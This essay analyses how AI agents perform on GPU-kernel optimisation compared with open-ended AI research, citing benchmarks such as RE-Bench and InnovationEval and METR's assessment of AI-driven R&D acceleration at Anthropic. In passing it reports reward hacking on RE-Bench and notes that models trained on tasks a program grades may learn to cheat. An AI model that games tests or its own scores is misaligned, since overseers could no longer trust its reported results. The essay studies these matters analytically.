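### Comparing kernels with open research

Agents have done well on many kernel tasks and badly on open-ended research, but the two sets of results come from very different comparisons.

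| Work | Agent's model | Agent's budget | What the agent had to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench kernel task | o1-preview | Repeated short runs | Experts with eight hours each |
| METR's KernelBench study | Four models from 2024 and early 2025 | Up to $35 per task | Plain PyTorch code, with no human attempts |
| Attention kernel for the B200 GPU | Claude Opus 4.6 | Seven days | Kernels that experts had tuned for months |
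| InnovationEval | Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,000 GPU-hours each | One successful published method |
| Shadow evaluations | Claude Opus 4.8 | Six days and $3,000 | The standard of a leading conference |

A difference in baselines alone can create an apparent gap. Suppose an agent is better than 70% of experts at both writing kernels and open research. It will beat a typical expert's kernel but lose to a paper that only the best 5% of experts could have written. Someone who compared the two results would wrongly conclude that the agent is worse at research. Different baselines could also hide a real gap, for instance if the kernel baseline were much harder to beat than the research baseline.

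Even on a single benchmark, assumptions about people can greatly change the result. METR estimated Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon on NanoGPT, the budget at which people become more cost-effective than the agent. For the same agent results, the horizon is $3,300 if a 1% improvement costs $2,500 in human labour, but it falls to $120 if the improvement costs $1,000 and rises to $14,400 if it costs $10,000.

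Comparisons within one study are better evidence, because the model and budget stay the same. In the shadow evaluations, the same agents handled nearly all the engineering but made poor research decisions, which shows that their engineering was adequate and their research was not. But people weren't given the same work under the same conditions, so the study doesn't show how far each was from what an expert would have done in six days.

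### A test with the same people on both kinds of task

A direct test would give the same people and agents both kinds of task. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for measuring general abilities, recommends that people and AI systems work with the same instructions and tools. It also recommends a representative sample of educated adults, but most adults cannot write a GPU kernel, so this test would need experts. It could work as follows:

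1. The organizers prepare 20 kernel tasks and 20 open research questions, each meant to take an expert about 40 hours. They draw the questions at random from a list of unpublished projects that includes failures.
2. They recruit 60 people with experience in both GPU programming and machine learning research. Each person does one task of each kind, in random order, so three people attempt every task.
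3. Every attempt by a person or an agent has the same deadline and the same budget in dollars, which covers wages, model fees and GPU time. An agent may divide its budget among several runs but has to choose one result to submit.
4. The organizers test the kernels on input sizes that no participant has seen. For the research questions, experts check the code and compare the reports without knowing who or what wrote them.
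5. The organizers publish every attempt, including failures.

For each task, the organizers would calculate how often an agent's result beats a person's. This win rate puts kernel and research tasks on the same scale. If agents win 70% of kernel comparisons and 40% of research comparisons, the gap is 30 percentage points. Because the same people do both kinds of task, hiring unusually strong or weak experts would change the gap less than it would change either win rate.

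*STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends calculating the necessary sample size in advance. If win rates vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin of error for the gap with 20 tasks of each kind is

1.96 × 30 × √(1/20 + 1/20) = 19 points

The test could therefore detect a 30-point gap but would probably miss a 10-point gap. With only eight tasks of each kind, the margin would be 29 points.

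The organizers would have to decide whether people may use AI. RE-Bench allowed it, while Jaffe and Sherburn did not let their experts use AI to design experiments or interpret results. A ban makes it clearer whose ability the test measures, but makes the test less like how researchers now work. A separate group of people working with agents could show what the two achieve together.

Even a clear gap would not show whether agents struggle with research questions because there is no score or because the questions are harder for them in other ways. To find out, the organizers could hide the running times from both people and agents on half of the kernel tasks.

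Jaffe and Sherburn spent an average of $9,123 per expert run, so 120 human attempts would cost about $1.1 million, not counting grading. A cheaper first step would be to have three experts attempt each of the four tasks from which Jaffe and Sherburn removed the score, for about $110,000.

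## What does the gap show about automating research judgment?

Agents do better when a task has a score, but that alone doesn't show that they lack research judgment, because fast feedback, training on checkable tasks, easily repeated attempts and published know-how could all produce a similar gap. Current agents seem to choose experiments well when a fixed score defines success, and much less well when they have to decide what counts as a good answer. Researchers disagree about whether this weakness will last and how much it will slow AI research. Anthropic's models have recently improved about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI, even though AI cannot yet independently make major contributions to the most important parts of training.

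### Five possible explanations

The explanations make different predictions, so the results can partly separate them.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Fast, cheap feedback | Agents do worse when the score is hidden or slow to arrive |
| Training on checkable tasks | Agents improve fastest on tasks that a program can grade, and would catch up elsewhere with suitable training |
| Many affordable attempts | Agents lose their lead when every attempt counts, not just the best |
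| Published know-how | Agents do worse when they can't draw on a known method |
| Lack of judgment | Agents make poor decisions even with enough feedback, money and information |

The number of attempts explains much of how agents performed in 2024. On RE-Bench, agents did best when METR split their time into short runs and kept the best one. The number of attempts explains less about newer models, since Opus 4.6's pass rate of 0.97 counts every run. A shortage of attempts doesn't explain the weak papers in the shadow evaluations, because the agents left more than half of their model credits unused.

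Feedback probably matters too, since agents seemed to do worse when Jaffe and Sherburn hid their scores from them. But agents in InnovationEval and MLS-Bench could measure how well their methods worked, and those methods still fell short of published ones. Scores can even mislead agents, because a good method often does badly at first due to a bug or an unsuitable setting, and an agent that trusts every result will drop it. Fable 5.1 may have made this mistake when it gave up on SDPO.

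Published know-how clearly helps agents. CoMind did much worse without other entrants' public code, and the agent that beat NVIDIA's attention kernel started from the source code of FlashAttention-4. But missing knowledge doesn't seem to be the main problem, because agents that had the answer in the SDPO paper still didn't match the paper's result.

The effect of training is harder to isolate. A program can grade millions of kernels during training, but an expert has to judge a research paper. A model trained mainly on what programs can grade should become good at raising scores, and may also learn to cheat. The reward hacking on RE-Bench fits this explanation, as does METR's finding that Opus 4.6 did better on that benchmark than its results on private tasks would suggest. None of these studies ran a clean test, which would train one copy of a model on checkable tasks and another on open-ended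 research, then compare them.

Agents could lack judgment because of how developers train them, so training and a lack of judgment aren't really competing explanations for the gap. If training is the cause, better training might fix the problem.

Jaffe and Sherburn's results are evidence that AI agents don't lack research judgment in general. Another agent did all the coding, so Opus 5.5 must have matched the best experts by choosing and interpreting experiments well. But the task always supplied the problem and the measure of success. In the shadow evaluations, the agents had to work out what a convincing answer would look like, and they did badly despite having enough time, money and criticism. Poor judgment is the most natural explanation. No expert attempted the same task in six days, however, so we don't know how many of the same mistakes people would have made.

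### Judgment in kernel work

Kernel engineers also need judgment to decide what to measure, whether a kernel has reached the hardware's limit, and when a design can't be fixed. In the attention-kernel project that people steered, their short questions often changed the agent's direction at these points.

*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reports what eight AI researchers and engineers thought AI might take over in their work, before agents became good at writing kernels. They already considered writing prototypes and debugging easier to automate than choosing research directions. They were unsure about performance engineering, which includes making code use less time and memory, and disagreed about how well AI could handle the reasoning it needs.

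If kernel work involves judgment, agents that beat expert kernels without help must either have some judgment or be able to replace it with search. Probably both are true. The unsteered agent that worked for seven days explored more than 500 ideas and saved 40 versions, which is at least 12 ideas for every version saved. This was practical because each idea took only about 20 minutes. InnovationEval's budget covered only around 125 training runs of the size in the SDPO experiments, so an agent that needed 500 tries would have exhausted it. At a company where one full-scale test costs millions of dollars, such an agent would be of little use without someone to narrow down the options.

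We can infer little about an agent's research judgment from the final speed of its kernel unless we also know how many experiments it needed. If two agents both double a kernel's speed, one with 30 experiments and the other with 600, they get the same score even though the first chose its experiments far better. Kernel tasks could be a practical way to measure how well agents choose experiments, since each experiment takes minutes and the result is hard to dispute. They would not measure whether an agent can choose a worthwhile research question.

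### The case for a lasting bottleneck

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The argument that these tasks differ in kind is that a score ranks attempts at one goal, whereas research often requires changing the goal. For example, an agent building an alarm for bad predictions can measure which of two alarms works better, but it can't learn from that measurement that it should be asking a different question. The repeat of the shadow evaluation supports this view, because a different model in a different scaffold used its whole budget and still produced no new contribution.

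A weakness in one part of research can hold back the rest. The formula for a faster kernel in a larger program applies here as well, and the AI as Normal Technology essay uses the principle behind it, known as Amdahl's law, to argue that research might speed up much less than its automated parts. If agents did half of the work 100 times as fast and the other half took as long as before, the whole would become

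1 / (0.5 + 0.5/100) = 1.98

times as fast. The essay adds that some bottlenecks stay hidden until others are gone. Few people realised how important training environments for reinforcement learning would be until models could make good use of them, and the same was true of energy for data centers before companies began spending hundreds of billions of dollars on them.

Kapoor and Narayanan leave open the possibility that agents will learn judgment. In their essay, they call poor performance on open-ended research an unresolved bottleneck and ask how quickly better training and scaffolds could remove it. Kapoor and colleagues also expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organizational change will do more than these capabilities to determine how fast society transforms.

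The shadow evaluations show a gap between these agents and the standard of a leading conference, but not whether it is growing or shrinking. Showing that it is growing would require measuring both sides at least twice, and so far the evaluations cover two questions and two models.

### The case for a temporary lag

Agents have already overcome several weaknesses that once looked fundamental. In 2024 they got stuck after a few hours on RE-Bench, but in early 2026 Opus 4.6 passed almost every run. It also did far better than Opus 4.5 on the scaling task, where agents can't see their score.

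Jaffe and Sherburn's hidden-score tests are a small check on whether the gap is growing. The table lists their compute multipliers for the same four tasks with and without a visible score.

| Model | Score visible | Score hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |
| Increase | 8-fold | 9.5-fold |

Between these two models, performance without a visible score improved at least as fast as performance with one. The numbers are uncertain, and a task with a hidden score still has a fixed goal, so it isn't open-ended research. But if the agents had only become better at hill-climbing, they should have improved much less when the score was hidden.

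Owen and Bye think AI is far from automating AI research, but they describe progress as exceptionally fast and say recent models score far better on InnovationEval than models from a year earlier would have. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if AI's help with research compounds, with each generation of models speeding up work on the next, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

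Developers would need a way to train the missing skills. They could reward agents for papers that experts like, but experts are slow and expensive. They could use AI reviewers instead, but a lenient reviewer would train agents to write papers it rates highly, even if the papers aren't good. Some failures may be easier to fix. For example, a scaffold can stop an agent from finishing with money left, although the repeat run shows that spending the money doesn't guarantee a better paper.

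Most of the evidence for rapid improvement also comes from tasks with scores. It shows that agents have improved at choosing experiments, forecasting results and persisting with a problem. We don't know whether they have improved as much at finding good questions.

### The case for progress through search

Agents might not need human-like judgment to advance AI. Much of AI development has measurable goals, such as lower prediction error, shorter training time or higher benchmark scores. An agent that runs thousands of experiments can find improvements that a person would have found with fewer, and the extra experiments are practical if each one takes little time and compute.

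Small gains also compound. A hundred improvements of 1% each, if they all work together, make training 1.01^100, or about 2.7, times as efficient. A company can then train a better model with the same hardware. AlphaEvolve, AIDE² and the agents on the NanoGPT speedrun all found useful improvements largely through search.

The AI as Normal Technology essay discusses this possibility but argues that it is unlikely to lead to explosive progress. It predicts that agents will bring quick gains where success is easy to verify, and says that companies already use them productively to make AI systems more efficient. It describes those gains as unlikely to spread to all of AI research.

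Some of the results support this doubt. Repeated runs on NanoGPT brought diminishing gains, and the evolutionary search in MLS-Bench found changes that didn't carry over to a hidden setting. The improved agent from AIDE² was not measurably better at making further improvements.

Someone also has to choose the score that the search optimizes. A measure that works on a small model may not predict which method will work on a large one, and a benchmark may reward something that users don't want. If people choose the goals and check the results, agents can speed up research a great deal without having good judgment. This doesn't automate judgment, but that may not matter much at first to a company that mainly wants better models.

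### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Evidence from inside AI companies shows what happens when people and agents work together, which controlled comparisons mostly leave out. The most detailed evidence from an outside group is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR, but it gave METR free use of its models and could redact any non-public information.

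METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, this score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

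Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Cotra points out that readers can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

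*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. An agent could score well on these tasks and still be poor at open-ended research. METR looked beyond benchmarks and found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that this could soon change.

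The assessment is therefore strong evidence against one version of the bottleneck argument, in which agents' poor judgment keeps them from speeding up research much. It doesn't show that their judgment is good, because Anthropic's researchers can supply the judgment the agents lack. METR also found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. But according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell whether METR considered judgment separately.

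### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic's public risk report in August had given a more cautious figure for the effect of AI on its research, "not yet by a factor of 2", according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

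In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, which could share Claude's blind spots about what good research requires.

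Mowshowitz reports that Benjamin Todd extended this trend and concluded that Claude would be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining 74% of the work is no harder to hand over than the first 26%. If Anthropic first gave Claude the work that was easiest to check, the work that needs the most judgment remains, and growth could slow. Even so, a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is hard to explain if agents are useful only for narrow optimization.

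In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The internal index it used to measure capability had kept rising at a steady rate. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organizational investment. But in an interview that The News International published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

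The two companies' figures don't directly contradict each other, because each used its own index and a share of code changes is not comparable with a share of research work. Google DeepMind's report shows that AI can write most of a company's code without a measurable effect on its progress. That fits the bottleneck argument better than METR's findings at Anthropic do. The result could also mean that Google DeepMind used its agents less effectively, or that its index responds slowly.

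### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have raised researchers' output by more than two. Cotra, who works at METR but neither worked on the assessment nor saw the unredacted version, estimates the increase in three steps:

1. Models improve through more training compute and through better algorithms. If each had supplied half of past progress and compute kept growing at the same rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.
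2. Better algorithms require both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress is proportional to √(labor × experiment compute). With the same compute, a speed-up of 2 to 3 therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labor.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the amount of labor needed keeps rising. Cotra puts the current figure at about 10, and calls it very uncertain.

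Anthropic employees informally report an increase of about 12, which is close to Cotra's estimate. These self-reports may be too high, because people with AI help often take on tasks that would not have been worth doing before.

If AI speeds up everything except judgment, the total speed-up can't exceed 1 divided by judgment's share of the working time before AI. The limit is 2 if judgment took half of the time and 10 if it took a tenth. So if Cotra's estimate of a tenfold increase is right, either judgment took no more than about a tenth of researchers' time, or AI speeds up judgment too.

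The smaller share is plausible, since Owen's interviewees said that high-level planning takes relatively little time but is crucial to a project's productivity. People could therefore keep making the main decisions while research became many times faster. But time spent is a poor measure of judgment's value, since one bad decision can waste a week of very fast experiments.

Kwa applies similar reasoning to the growth in Anthropic's code. If coding once took half of working time and the other half were a strict bottleneck, the company could at most double its code output, however fast coding became. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports that daily code per engineer had reached more than 45 times its 2024 level. Other work evidently doesn't strictly limit how much code the company produces, but it could still limit how much of that code is useful.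 A commenter on Kwa's post reported testing more product ideas at lower cost, but finding good ones about as often as before.

### What researchers expected in 2024 and 2025

Owen's interviewees agreed in 2024 that automation over the next five years would mainly affect coding and debugging, rather than creating hypotheses or analysing results, but they disagreed about the pace. The two most optimistic expected that within five years, agents would turn written descriptions into working experiments without help, which might automate half or more of their own work. Two others expected only a modest effect, and one called a productivity gain of 20 to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound.

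The agents' good engineering and poor research decisions in the shadow evaluations suggest that the interviewees were broadly right about the order in which research tasks would be automated. The optimists were closer on the pace. Little more than two years after the interviews, Jaffe and Sherburn's test already depends on an agent that turns descriptions into experiments. There were exceptions to the expected order. The interviewees thought that monitoring training runs would be relatively easy to automate, but a ResearchGym agent failed to notice that its own training job had stalled.

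Some tests the interviewees proposed needed less judgment than they had assumed. They suggested testing high-level planning by asking an agent to improve a key measure in a large project by any means. The NanoGPT speedrun is similar on a smaller scale, and agents beat the human record without a fundamentally new method. For analyzing results, the interviewees suggested having an agent work out scaling laws, as in the RE-Bench task that Opus 4.6 usually passed. Either these models have acquired some of the skills the interviewees considered hard, or people had underestimated how much search and known techniques could achieve.

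In April 2025 Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, guessed that agents' time horizons on well-defined tasks would double every three to four months, while their ability to do more realistic work would double only every seven months. He reasoned that developers can more easily apply reinforcement learning to tasks with clear success criteria. He had also noticed that models were improving faster on such tasks than at working with METR's own code.

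The forecast for well-defined tasks held up well. *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time at about 3.5 months for recent models, or a tenfold increase per year. A seven-month doubling time would give only a 3.3-fold increase. If both parts of Kwa's forecast were right, the time horizon would have grown 35-fold on well-defined tasks and 6-fold on realistic ones over 18 months.

No comparable series exists for realistic tasks, so the forecast of slower progress there is still largely untested. Testing it may become harder, because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Forecasts of the overall effect on research have been less accurate than Kwa's. According to Mowshowitz, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15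 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's central estimate for Anthropic.
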